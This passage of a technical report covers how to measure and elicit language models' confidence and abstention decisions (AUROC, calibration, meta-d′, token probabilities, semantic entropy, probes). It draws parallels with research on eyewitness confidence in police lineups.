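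Goldsmith lists a separate measure for this second problem, *control sensitivity*, which is how closely the decision to answer follows confidence. Among students it is usually very high, with rank correlations often averaging 0.95 or more, but some studies have found it lower in older adults and people with mental illness. A language model's decisions may not follow its confidence reports as closely as students' decisions follow theirs.

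AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so it can't show whether answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, or where on the curve the model operates. It also averages over the whole curve, including thresholds that few operators would want because they let through most of the wrong answers.

*Expected calibration error*, the usual measure of calibration, is the gap between average confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, averaged over all answers. It doesn't measure whether a model gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, as the earlier example of constant confidence showed. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* compares two models. The first is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence. The second is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence on its right answers and 60% on its wrong ones. The first has no calibration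 error, while the second has an error of 0.16 even though its confidence is far more useful.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. It ranks that pair sensibly, at 0.09 for the first model and 0.074 for the second. But it also depends on accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% scores 0.05, while the model in the table scores about 0.17, even if its stated confidence at each level exactly matches the share of answers it gets right. The 95% model scores better because it is right more often, although its confidence can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

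### Meta-d′

A model that is good at a task may also have more informative confidence just because it has better evidence. Psychologists developed *meta-d′* to separate skill at the task from how informative the confidence is. It works most naturally with a two-way choice, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, followed by a confidence rating.

The evaluator first calculates an ordinary d′ for the task, which here measures how well the model tells positive sentences from negative ones. The evaluator then counts how often the model gives each confidence rating when it is right and when it is wrong. A fitting program estimates the d′ that an ideal observer, who uses all the available evidence when rating confidence, would need to produce those counts. This value is called meta-d′, and dividing it by the actual d′ gives the *M-ratio*. A ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects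 all the evidence behind the choice, and a ratio of 0.7 means that some of that evidence was lost. The ratio can exceed 1 if the confidence rating uses information that the choice did not.

In *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) ran this procedure on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, and separately tested whether a stated risk shifts the criterion. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The first task had 2,000 trials and the others had 1,000 each, with confidence rated on a five-point scale. Every model's confidence was informative on every task, but every M-ratio was below 1, so all three models could improve their confidence ratings without getting better at the tasks.

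On the deleted-word task, GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of either other model. Its M-ratio was also higher, but not by enough to be conclusive. A plain AUROC would probably have made GPT-5's confidence look much better here, mostly because GPT-5 was better at spotting the missing word. On the sentiment task, the three models had about the same d′, but DeepSeek's M-ratio was 0.16 lower than GPT-5's and 0.20 lower than Mistral's. Mistral's M-ratio also varied by up to 0.20 between tasks, so one task may not be enough to characterize a model. Servajean and Servajean also note that recent work has questioned whether the M-ratio is independent of task performance and overconfidence.

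Questions with open answers are harder to fit into this scheme, because they offer no two-way choice. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, the second of Cacioli's two 2026 papers, tried it with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 224,000 answers to trivia and search-engine questions. The evidence was again the average log-probability of the answer's words. On the trivia questions, Mistral came first by AUROC and last by M-ratio, while Gemma came last by AUROC and tied for first by M-ratio:

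| Model | d′ | AUROC | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.60 | 0.861 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 1.41 | 0.843 | 1.05 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.39 | 0.838 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.95 | 0.752 | 1.05 |

The paper's conclusion that Mistral discriminates best but monitors itself worst is doubtful. Both d′ and meta-d′ came from the same log-probabilities, so there was no separate confidence report in which information could get lost. If the two bell curves had equal widths, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ would have to be about 1. Mistral's widths are the most unequal of the three models for which Cacioli measured them, and this alone might explain its low ratio.

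AUROC is more relevant to someone choosing a model that will abstain, because it measures how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the reason for the separation. The M-ratio is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether the same model could give better confidence reports.

### What changes sensitivity and what changes the criterion

With both quantities measured, we can ask which of them a given change to a model affects. Temperature, as mentioned earlier, affects both. In Cacioli's first paper, with 168,000 answers from three models at seven settings, AUROC rose with temperature for all three models on both sets of questions, by between 0.07 and 0.15 from the lowest setting to the highest. For the base version of Llama-3-8B on trivia, it went from 0.751 to 0.857, while the criterion moved from −2.51 to −1.43. (The models had no option to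 abstain, so the criterion here roughly describes how high their answers sit on a fixed log-probability scale.)

The model's accuracy fell steeply over the same range, so it hadn't learned anything. A high temperature spreads out the log-probabilities, and some of the extra errors presumably come from sampling unlikely words, which are easy to detect by their low log-probability. An operator who picked the temperature with the best AUROC would get a model that flags errors well largely because it makes many obvious ones.

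Measured sensitivity also depends on the measure of confidence. Cacioli had the models score the correct answer and their own wrong answer to the same question. Log-probability barely separated these (sensitivity near 0), but easily separated correct answers from wrong answers picked at random (1.7 to 3.4). A model's own mistakes are fluent, and log-probability rises with fluency as well as truth. Another kind of confidence report could give the same model a different d′.

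*AgentAbstain* used 263 pairs of tasks instead of the two passes. Each pair has one task that an agent should carry out and a nearly identical one that it should not, for instance because two of the instructions contradict each other. The task designers decided where abstention was right, so d′ measures how well an agent detects flawed tasks rather than its own errors. Across 17 models, d′ ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

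DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, compared earlier, both have a d′ near 1.3, but the criterion moved from 0.49 in V3.2 to 0.76 in V4 Pro. Positive values mean a readiness to act. The 95% interval for the shift is 0.14 to 0.41, so it is probably real. The paper suggests that training that rewards action would produce this pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, from different developers, show the same independence, with nearly equal d′ (1.73 and 1.78) but very different criteria (0.01 and 0.47).

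*AgentAbstain* also tested adding a cautious instruction to the system prompt. A mild version, one sentence permitting the agent to decline or ask a question, moved DeepSeek V4 Pro's criterion from 0.76 to 0.38 and left d′ at 1.35. A strong version, which listed the checks to make before acting, moved the criterion about as far, to 0.40, but also raised d′ to 1.80. The list therefore seems to have helped the model notice problems, as well as making it more cautious. However, the people who wrote the list knew what kinds of flaws the benchmark contained, and an ordinary operator wouldn't. For Claude Opus 4.7, which was already close to neutral, the strong version changed the criterion but not d′, and the share of pairs it got entirely right fell from 59% to 51%.

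### Where the measurements go wrong

A grader that marks right answers wrong makes a model look less sensitive and more lenient. If it did this to 30% of the right answers in the two-pass example, d′ would drop from 1.37 to 0.95, and the false-alarm rate would rise from 30% to 46%. That error rate is realistic, since when Cacioli had 1,200 automatic gradings checked by hand, 30.1% of the right answers had been marked wrong, mostly because the answer key lacked an acceptable variant or the model was wordy. Cacioli argues that such errors lower sensitivity in every condition alike. That is plausible for one model at different temperatures, but less so for a comparison between a wordy model and a terse one. These errors produce a cluster of "wrong" answers at the highest confidence, which are the ones to reread first. In the table of confidence levels, the top row would show 92 wrong answers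 instead of 20.

Deciding whether a reply counts as an abstention also takes judgment. *AgentAbstain* used GPT-5.4 as the judge, and it disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on only 4 of 200 replies. But replacing it with Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed the order of the top two models, which were nearly tied.

When a cell is empty, d′ has no finite value, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. This happens, for example, if a model answers every question it would get right. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts, but the result then depends on the number of questions. A hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 30% give a d′ of about 2.5 with 20 questions in each row, and about 3.7 with 600 and 400. Sparse data can also affect the intervals. At the lowest temperature, Cacioli's estimate of Mistral's sensitivity had an interval from 1.51 to 4.55, while the interval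 for its criterion had zero width, which suggests that the estimate had hit a limit. Grouping the answers into bins of equal size, instead of equal width, lowered Mistral's sensitivity from 1.68–2.15 to 1.45–1.59.

Grouping may also explain why Cacioli's two papers disagree. The first gives Mistral a lower AUROC than Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the trivia questions, while the second gives it a higher one, although the answers came from the same data collection. There may be another cause, since Cacioli found AUROC stable under different groupings in the first paper. Calculating AUROC from the ungrouped scores is safest.

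Unequal widths are harder to spot, because they can make a change of criterion look like a change of sensitivity. Suppose the evidence for wrong answers has a standard deviation of 1, and the evidence for right ones has a standard deviation of 1.67 and a peak 1.5 higher. A criterion at 0.5 gives 73% hits and 31% false alarms, so the formula for d′ returns 1.10. A criterion at 2 gives 38% hits and 2% false alarms, and the formula returns 1.70, although the evidence is the same. A plot of z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) for each confidence level can be used to check for this. Equal widths give a straight line with a slope of 1. Cacioli's slopes were between 0.52 and 0.87, so the evidence varied more for right answers than for wrong ones. When the slope is far from 1, d′ from a single free-answer pass is a poor basis for comparing two models with different criteria, and AUROC is better.

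The two-pass method also assumes that the model would give the same answer both times. People usually do. In their first experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith found that only 1.1% of answers changed between the passes, and they dropped those from the analysis. Models can be much less stable. When *AgentAbstain* ran its tasks three times, GPT-5.5's result varied on 10% of the tasks it should have carried out and 16% of those it should have declined. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 23% and 37%, even at a temperature of 0. An answer that is right in the forced pass and wrong in the free pass counts as a hit, although the user would see a fabrication. Comparing the answers shows how often this happens, but only for questions the model answered both times. Repeating the forced pass gives an estimate for the rest. The rough calculation for GPT-5-mini in the first section could not account for this,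 because it used only the totals from each pass.

The order of the passes can also matter. In Koriat and Goldsmith's second experiment, the average threshold was 75% for students who took the forced pass first and 56% for those who took it second. Most of the difference came from the misleading questions. With a model, running each pass in a new conversation keeps one from influencing the other.

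The sign of the criterion, c, means different things in different papers. In this report the signal is a right candidate answer, so a positive c means that the model leans towards abstaining. *AgentAbstain* treats a task that calls for abstention as the signal and abstaining as the hit, so a positive c means that the agent leans towards acting. Switching conventions leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so DeepSeek V4 Pro's 0.76 becomes −0.76. If a model that rarely abstains has a positive c, the paper has coded abstention as the signal.

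## Ways to obtain a confidence report from a model

Applying a 75% threshold requires a number to compare with it. That number can come from the model's stated confidence, the probabilities it gives to the words of its answer, agreement among repeated answers, a second pass in which the model judges its own answer, or a classifier trained on the model's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested 27 variants, of which 11 need only the model's text output and 16 need access to its internals.

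| Source | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text output | A few words |
| Token probability | Probabilities of the output | Almost none |
| Agreement | Text output | Several full answers |
| Second pass | Text output, and usually one token's probability | One short pass |
| Activation classifier | The model's weights, and questions with known answers | Training, then almost none |

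### One question, three reports

Suppose a user asks a model when the Forth Bridge in Scotland opened. The model replies "It opened in 1890", which is right, and states 95% confidence. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

A model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability. Suppose the four tokens of this answer had probabilities of 30%, 70%, 90% and 60%. Their product is 11%, but much of that doubt is about phrasing, since the model could have begun with "The bridge" or just "1890". The average log-probability, converted back to a probability, is 58%, and the probability of the year alone is 60%.

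The operator then asks the question ten more times. Three replies are "1890", two are "It opened in 1890", one is "4 March 1890", three are "1882" and one is "1887". No single wording appears more than three times, but six of the ten replies give the right year, so agreement is 60%.

With a threshold of 75%, the model gives the answer if the threshold is applied to its stated confidence, and abstains if it is applied to token probability or agreement. The overconfident report happens to give the better result here. If the model had instead answered "1882" every time, with a high token probability and a stated confidence of 95%, it would have given a fabricated answer under all three methods.

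Agreement among samples matches the probability of the year because the model picks each year about as often as the probability it assigns to that year. Repeated sampling therefore adds little beyond the token probability when the answer is one token. It is more useful when the wording varies or when the model reasons before answering.

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a case in which token probabilities and repeated sampling seemed to disagree about a model's confidence. A small model answered D to a multiple-choice question with near-certainty (a token entropy of 0.000 bits), yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. The right answer was B. Sampling from those token probabilities would have produced D almost every time, so the samples were probably drawn at a different temperature or with a different prompt. Anyone comparing the two methods should use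 the same settings for both.

### Asking for a number

Stated confidence is the easiest report to obtain and works with any model, but models use the scale badly. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to give a whole number from 0 to 100 with each answer. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78–92% of its reports. GPT-5.2 gave 95 for 42% of its answers and was right on 85% of those, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers and was right on 79%.

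This clustering limits what a threshold can do. Even the strictest setting accepts every answer that Gemini rates 100, so an operator who needs 90% accuracy can't get it this way. Relabelling 100 as 79% wouldn't help, because those answers would still share one score. Gemini's answers at 100 were also hardly more accurate than its answers overall, 78% of which were correct. That is difficult to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.79 that Dai and Wang report for Gemini.

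A coarser scale may help a little. On a 0–20 scale, the M-ratio rose for every model tested, including from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini. A 0–5 scale was too coarse, and a 60–100 scale made the reports worse because the models kept choosing values near the top. The 0–20 scale kept its advantage when Dai and Wang changed the temperature and prompt wording, though they tested those changes on only one or two models. Their measure also depends on a single cut-off at 90% or 95% confidence, so an operator should compare AUROC on both scales before switching.

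Token probabilities, where available, offer another way to avoid clustering. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averages the digits from 0 to 9 that the model could write when it states its confidence, weighting each by its probability. Each digit stands for the middle of a range, so 9 means 95%. If a model gives 60% to 9, 30% to 6 and 10% to 2, the reported confidence is 0.6 × 95 + 0.3 × 65 + 0.1 × 25, or 79%, although the model would most often have written 9.

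Confidence reports in words don't seem clearly better or worse than reports in numbers. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared a 0–100 number with ten labelled levels of confidence in four models that answered without reasoning first. AUROC was 0.51–0.68 for numbers and 0.53–0.65 for labels. On one set of questions, however, Gemma 4 reported 100 more than 98% of the time, while its labels still varied. Both formats were generally better at predicting whether a model would later stand by its answer than whether the answer was right.

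A model can state its confidence with its answer or in a separate pass. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tried three wordings of each kind on three open reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. A plain request in the same pass gave AUROCs of 0.73 in maths, 0.77 in science and 0.70 in the humanities. Asking the model to check the steps of its working in a separate pass gave 0.74, 0.76 and 0.71, differences of 0.01 that hardly justify another long run. Asking it to look for hedging in its working, also in a separate pass, did worst in all three areas.

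### Token probabilities

In the four models Kumaran studied, token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62–0.80. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) also asked whether this evidence behaves like the evidence in signal detection theory.

In one study, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that accepts images, had to choose which of two patches of visual noise had the higher contrast. The researchers measured evidence as the gap between the model's raw scores, or *logits*, for the two possible answers. Among pairs of equal difficulty, answers with a wider gap were more often right. As the pairs became easier, the gap widened for right answers but narrowed for wrong ones. Signal detection theory predicts this pattern, because on an easy pair noise rarely pushes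 the evidence more than slightly past the boundary into a wrong answer. The pattern also appeared when the model judged which of two cities had more people, and it largely held in three other models. It did not appear in full on more complex questions about images.

Kumaran and colleagues then showed Qwen its earlier contrast answers and told it to withhold any with less than a 60% chance of being right. Qwen withheld 87.7% of them. Of the answers it gave, 99.95% were right, compared with 92.2% when it had to answer every question. A cut-off on the logit gap would have matched Qwen's decision on 91.6% of trials.

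That match is weaker than it sounds, because two unrelated rules that each withhold 87.7% of answers would agree on about 78% of trials. If the cut-off withheld as many answers as Qwen did, about a third of the answers Qwen gave fell below it. Of the answers Qwen withheld, 91.2% were correct, so it was far stricter than its instructions required. The experiment supports the idea that token evidence largely drives abstention, but only for one small model and one visual task. It doesn't show that the model could apply a stated threshold.

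Reasoning makes token probabilities harder to use. By the time a reasoning model writes its final answer, its working has usually settled what the answer will be, so the answer's token has a probability near 100% whether it is right or wrong. To get a usable reading from Gemini Flash 3, Kumaran and colleagues cut off its working at 90% of its length and asked for the answer at that point. They found that stated confidence beat token probability in four of seven comparisons on reasoning models. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found that a high answer log-probability from Qwen3-8B predicted a right answer with reasoning mode off, but a wrong one with it on.

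### Agreement and semantic entropy

Agreement works well when a model picks a different wrong answer each time. The difficulty with free text is deciding which answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, automated this step. Their method samples ten answers to a question and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model. It then measures how spread out the groups are:

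H = −Σ p log p

In the simplest version, p is the share of answers in each group. The result, *semantic entropy*, is zero when all the answers mean the same thing. In the Forth Bridge example, groups of six, three and one give 1.30 bits. Dividing by the largest possible value, log₂ 10 (3.32 bits), gives 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) uses this scaling to compare results from different numbers of samples.

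However, the grouping rule can separate answers that agree. "4 March 1890" implies "1890", but not vice versa, so applying the rule strictly would put them in separate groups and raise the entropy to 1.69 bits. Farquhar and colleagues report a case in which the method flagged a correct answer because some samples gave a full date and others only the year.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping, 0.698 for a second pass and 0.687 for a classifier on activations. Farquhar and colleagues warned that the method detects only arbitrary errors and misses those a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned in training.

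*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) later measured how serious this limitation is by sampling 15 answers per question and separating the errors that models repeated every time from those that varied. Semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.82–0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36–0.54 on the repeated ones. The low scores on repeated errors follow almost from the definition, since a repeated error has zero entropy while right answers sometimes vary. More importantly, larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more, so repeated errors made up a larger share of their errors.

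Wrong answers that stay consistent across samples are common in practice. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that nearly half of unanimous answers are wrong in some datasets. On TruthfulQA's misconception questions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured an AUROC of just 0.58 for semantic entropy. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. At least 80% of the samples agreed in 77% of cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. Some of this agreement came from a preference for particular option positions, so shuffling the options between samples is a sensible precaution.

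Reasoning seems to make errors more repetitive. In Althoubi's experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, two wrong answers to the same maths question matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% of the time with it. The rate rose in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, so agreement didn't become a proportionally worse guide to correctness. But taking more samples from the same model still can't reveal an error it makes every time.

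A different model can sometimes catch an error that the first model repeats consistently. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer every time. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) also found that different models seldom share their repeated errors in programming tasks. But Ding found that smaller GPT and Claude models picked the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, so errors aren't independent across models.

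### Asking the model to judge its answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known second-pass method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They gave a model a question and one of its own answers, then asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. The probability of the token for "True" is the confidence report, called *P(True)*. The models had up to 52 billion parameters, and larger ones generally judged their answers better. Without examples in the prompt, the reports were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Adding twenty worked examples improved the calibration. On short-answer tasks, it also helped to show the model five of its sampled answers before it judged one of them.

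Variants of the token, such as "True" and "TRUE", can split the probability, so *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* adds up their probabilities. If token probabilities aren't available, the model can state its confidence as a number in the second pass instead, as in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026).

Results since 2022 have been mixed. The second pass greatly outperformed average log-probability on the science questions described earlier. On questions about tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) measured AUROCs of only 0.51–0.61 for P(True) across several models. The method's weakness is that the same model produces and judges the answer, so false information that led to the answer is also likely to make the model approve the answer.

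Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to report confidence before answering. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model to predict the share that were right, which they called *P(IK)*, for "I know". Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a story-completion task. Training on several kinds of task raised the story-completion AUROC to 0.85.

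If a model reports its confidence before answering, a system can skip questions the model will probably get wrong, or run a search instead. P(IK) rose when the prompt included a document containing the answer, as it should. But P(IK) is a single estimate for the whole question, so it can't be used to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. If a model gets a question right half the time, the most accurate P(IK) is 50%, whichever answer the model gives.

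### Classifiers on activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether its answer is right. Running it takes very little compute, but training one requires the model's weights and a set of questions with known answers. A probe's performance depends on the layer it uses. For Gemma 3 4B, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.62 for a probe on the first layer and 0.84 for one on a middle layer.

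Of the methods Tan and colleagues tested, probes performed best on repeated errors, with AUROCs of 0.75–0.86. When they trained the probes on one set of questions and tested them on another, the range fell to 0.69–0.79. Adding a second probe that used another model's activations as it read the same answer raised the original range to 0.81–0.93.

A high AUROC doesn't prove that a probe has found information that simpler signals miss. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.81 for a probe and 0.78 for a classifier that used only the text. In Kumaran's tests on Gemma 4, a probe for correctness reached 0.66, about the same as token probability and two kinds of stated confidence combined. Before investing in a probe, an operator should check whether simpler features of the text do nearly as well.

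### How the methods compare

The table gives AUROCs from comparisons published in 2025 and 2026. Figures are comparable only within a row, because the models and questions differ.

| Comparison | Models and questions | Stated | Token probability | P(True) | Agreement | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran | Four non-reasoning models, factual and exam questions | 0.51–0.68 | 0.62–0.80 | – | – | 0.66 (Gemma 4 only) |
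| *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* | Gemma 3 4B | 0.55 | 0.70 | – | – | 0.62–0.84 |
| *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* | Llama-3.3-70B, questions about tables | 0.52 | – | at most 0.57 | 0.75 | – |
| Del and colleagues | Three reasoning models, 17 tasks | 0.69–0.74 | – | – | 0.71–0.79 | – |
| Tan and colleagues, varying errors | Four models of 7–14 billion parameters, trivia and science | – | 0.65–0.86 | 0.67–0.85 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.86–0.96 |
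| Tan and colleagues, repeated errors | The same | – | 0.46–0.63 | 0.53–0.75 | 0.36–0.54 | 0.75–0.86 |

Stated confidence is weak in the first three rows of the table, all for models that answered without long reasoning. For Gemma 3 4B, 97.7% of the stated values were at the top of the scale. The reasoning models gave more useful numbers, but their tasks were also different. For those models, the table compares one stated report with agreement among eight answers, so agreement's small advantage required about eight times as much computation.

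Ding's comparison used 50 questions, too few to show which method best predicts correctness. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but the margins of error were far wider than the differences.

### Choosing a method

When an operator has access only to a model's text output and can run the model only once, the practical choice is to ask it for a confidence score alongside its answer. This method works best with reasoning models. The operator should check how the scores cluster before setting a threshold.

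A second sample is probably the best use of extra money for a reasoning model. Del and colleagues averaged the share of samples that gave the most common answer with the mean confidence stated in those samples. With two samples, this average had AUROCs of 0.84 in maths, 0.80 in science and 0.75 in the humanities, compared with 0.81, 0.78 and 0.73 for eight samples of the better single method. The exact weighting hardly mattered. The two signals complement each other because two samples can only agree or disagree, and stated confidence can rank the answers within each group. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes a simple alternative, which weights each sampled answer by its stated confidence. Either method produces a score that an operator needs to convert to a probability before comparing it with a correctness threshold.

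For a model that answers without reasoning, token probability is the first thing to try if the provider supplies it and the answers are short. P(True) is also worth testing because it takes little extra compute. If only text is available, sampling five to ten answers and grouping them by meaning is likely to work better than asking the model to state its confidence as a number, especially for names and dates, where wrong answers tend to vary between samples.

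An operator with the model's weights and a few thousand marked questions can train a probe, but should retest it whenever the kind of question changes. Drawing more samples from the same model is mostly a waste of money for subjects full of common misconceptions. A second model from a different developer, or a check against a reliable document, is more likely to catch errors there.

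## What eyewitness research found about confidence and accuracy

An operator who has a confidence report still has to decide how far to trust it. Psychologists have studied the same problem with eyewitnesses since the 1970s, because juries often convict people on the word of a confident witness. For about twenty years, most of them thought a witness's confidence was nearly worthless as evidence. Many now think it is very good evidence if the police ask for it at the right moment and in the right way.

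### The lineup as a detection task

In a police lineup, a witness looks at several people, now usually in photographs, and either identifies one as the culprit or says that the culprit isn't there. One of them is the *suspect*, who may or may not be guilty. The others, usually five in the United States, are *fillers*. They look similar to the suspect, and the police know they are innocent.

| | Witness picks the suspect | Witness picks a filler | Witness picks nobody |
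|---|---|---|---|
| **Suspect is guilty** | Hit | Known error | Miss |
| **Suspect is innocent** | False alarm | Known error | Correct rejection |

Fillers protect innocent suspects, because a witness who guesses in a fair six-person lineup will pick the suspect only one time in six. They also expose some mistakes, since the police know at once that a witness who picks a filler is wrong, and nobody goes to trial because of that pick. The dangerous error is picking an innocent suspect, because the police can't tell it from a correct identification.

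Most of the evidence comes from staged crimes. Volunteers watch someone snatch a purse, for example, and later see a lineup. About half of the lineups include the culprit, and the rest include a lookalike instead. The experimenters therefore know which identifications are right.

### From correlations to accuracy at each level of confidence

Early studies calculated the correlation between witnesses' confidence and their accuracy, counting a right decision as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The results were mostly between 0 and 0.20, according to *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017). In 1995, Sporer and colleagues pooled 30 experiments and found a correlation of 0.41 among witnesses who picked someone. Researchers often cited even this result as evidence of a weak relationship, and courts accepted this view. Georgia's Supreme Court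 advised judges in 2005 to stop telling jurors that they could consider a witness's certainty. New Jersey's 2012 jury instructions describe confidence as "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy".

Juslin, Olsson and Winman objected in 1996 that correlation was the wrong measure, because it can be low even when witnesses are perfectly calibrated. If half of a group of witnesses report 60% confidence and the other half 80%, and each half is right exactly that often, the correlation is only 0.22. If the two halves instead report 10% and 90%, again with perfect calibration, it is 0.80. The thesis *Realism of confidence in witness identification of faces and voices* found in a meta-analysis that correlation and calibration were only weakly related.

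The low correlation in the 60–80% group does reflect a real weakness, since confidence in that group does little to separate right answers from wrong ones (the AUROC is 0.62, against 0.90 for the other group). Correlation is a rough measure of discrimination, and the early researchers were right that discrimination was often modest. But they were wrong to conclude that a very confident witness is unreliable. A juror wants to know how often witnesses this confident are right, which a correlation doesn't measure.

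A calibration curve, which shows how often witnesses are right at each level of confidence, describes the relationship better than a correlation does. In a 2006 experiment by Brewer and Wells, witnesses who picked someone with 0–20% confidence were right 26.6% of the time, and those with 90–100% confidence were right 84.9% of the time. The correlations between confidence and accuracy in the same data were only 0.32 and 0.36.

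The calibration curve still counts every filler pick as an error, although no jury ever hears from a witness who identified a filler as the culprit. In 2015, Laura Mickes proposed leaving those picks out. The method, called *confidence-accuracy characteristic* analysis, calculates for each level of confidence:

accuracy = guilty suspects picked / (guilty suspects picked + innocent suspects picked)

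Many experiments don't designate an innocent suspect in the lineups without the culprit. Researchers then estimate how many witnesses would pick an innocent suspect by dividing the total number of wrong picks from those lineups by the number of people in each lineup. In an example from Wixted and Wells, witnesses viewing eight-person lineups make 80 right picks when the culprit is present and 80 wrong picks when the culprit is absent. If every wrong pick counts, accuracy is 50%. But only about 10 of the wrong picks would be of an innocent suspect, so the accuracy of suspect identifications is 80/90, or 89%.

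This step accounts for much of the difference between the pessimistic and optimistic figures. For a six-person lineup, it raises the accuracy figure from 85% to 97% without any change in the witnesses or their memories. The higher figure is the right one for a juror, but the lower one is more relevant where wrong answers aren't marked as wrong, as with a language model.

### Pristine conditions and the laboratory results

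Wixted and Wells argue that confidence is highly informative if the police follow five rules, which they call *pristine* conditions. The rules come from a 1998 white paper that Wells and colleagues wrote for the American Psychology-Law Society.

1. The lineup contains only one suspect. If everyone in it is a suspect, a witness who guesses can't fail.
2. The suspect doesn't stand out. Someone who knows only the witness's description of the culprit shouldn't be able to tell which person is the suspect.
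3. The police warn the witness that the culprit may not be in the lineup.
4. The officer running the lineup doesn't know which person is the suspect, and so can't give it away. This is called *double-blind* testing.
5. The officer records the witness's confidence at the time of the identification.

Eyewitnesses can usefully express their confidence in words or numbers. According to Palo Alto University's *Making Determinations About the Accuracy of Eyewitnesses' Identifications of Criminal Suspects*, a 2021 study found that both "I'm 95% confident" and "I'm absolutely sure" carry information about accuracy when the police follow good practice.

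Wixted and Wells reanalysed 20 studies that used fair lineups and took confidence ratings within minutes. Fifteen of them used a scale from 0 to 100. On average, suspect identifications made with 90–100% confidence were 97.1% accurate (94.2% to 99.7% across studies), and those made with 0–20% confidence were 63.7% accurate (37.5% to 83.3%). Random picking would have given about 50%, so the least confident identifications were only weak evidence of guilt. When Wixted and Wells counted filler picks as errors in the same data, calibration was almost perfect.

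Conditions that weaken memory mostly reduced the number of highly confident witnesses, but those who were still highly confident were about as accurate as under better conditions. This was true when witnesses saw the culprit for 5 seconds instead of 90, when they waited a week before the lineup, and when the culprit had a weapon or was of a different race from the witness. In one study it held for delays of up to nine months. Witnesses seem to notice that their memory is poor and lower their confidence accordingly.

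Highly confident witnesses aren't always accurate. In a study of faces seen from far away, high-confidence decisions were always less than 90% accurate, and only about 70% accurate at the longest distances. That study asked for 16 separate yes-or-no decisions and didn't use lineups, so the result may not apply to lineups. Confidence is a worse guide to accuracy for voices than for faces. *Realism of confidence in witness identification of faces and voices* reports that people who identified a voice were overconfident, and that their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, even in easy tasks.

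Unfair lineups do the most to make confident identifications less accurate. Wetmore and colleagues found in 2015 that identifications made with the highest confidence were 100% accurate with fair lineups and 80% accurate with biased ones. In a 2016 experiment by Colloff and colleagues, the culprit had a distinctive feature such as a black eye. When only the suspect in the lineup had that feature, high-confidence accuracy was about 66%. When everyone had it, or the researchers covered it up, accuracy was about 86%. Even 86% is well below the usual figure for fair lineups, and Wixted and Wells could find no obvious reason for the difference.

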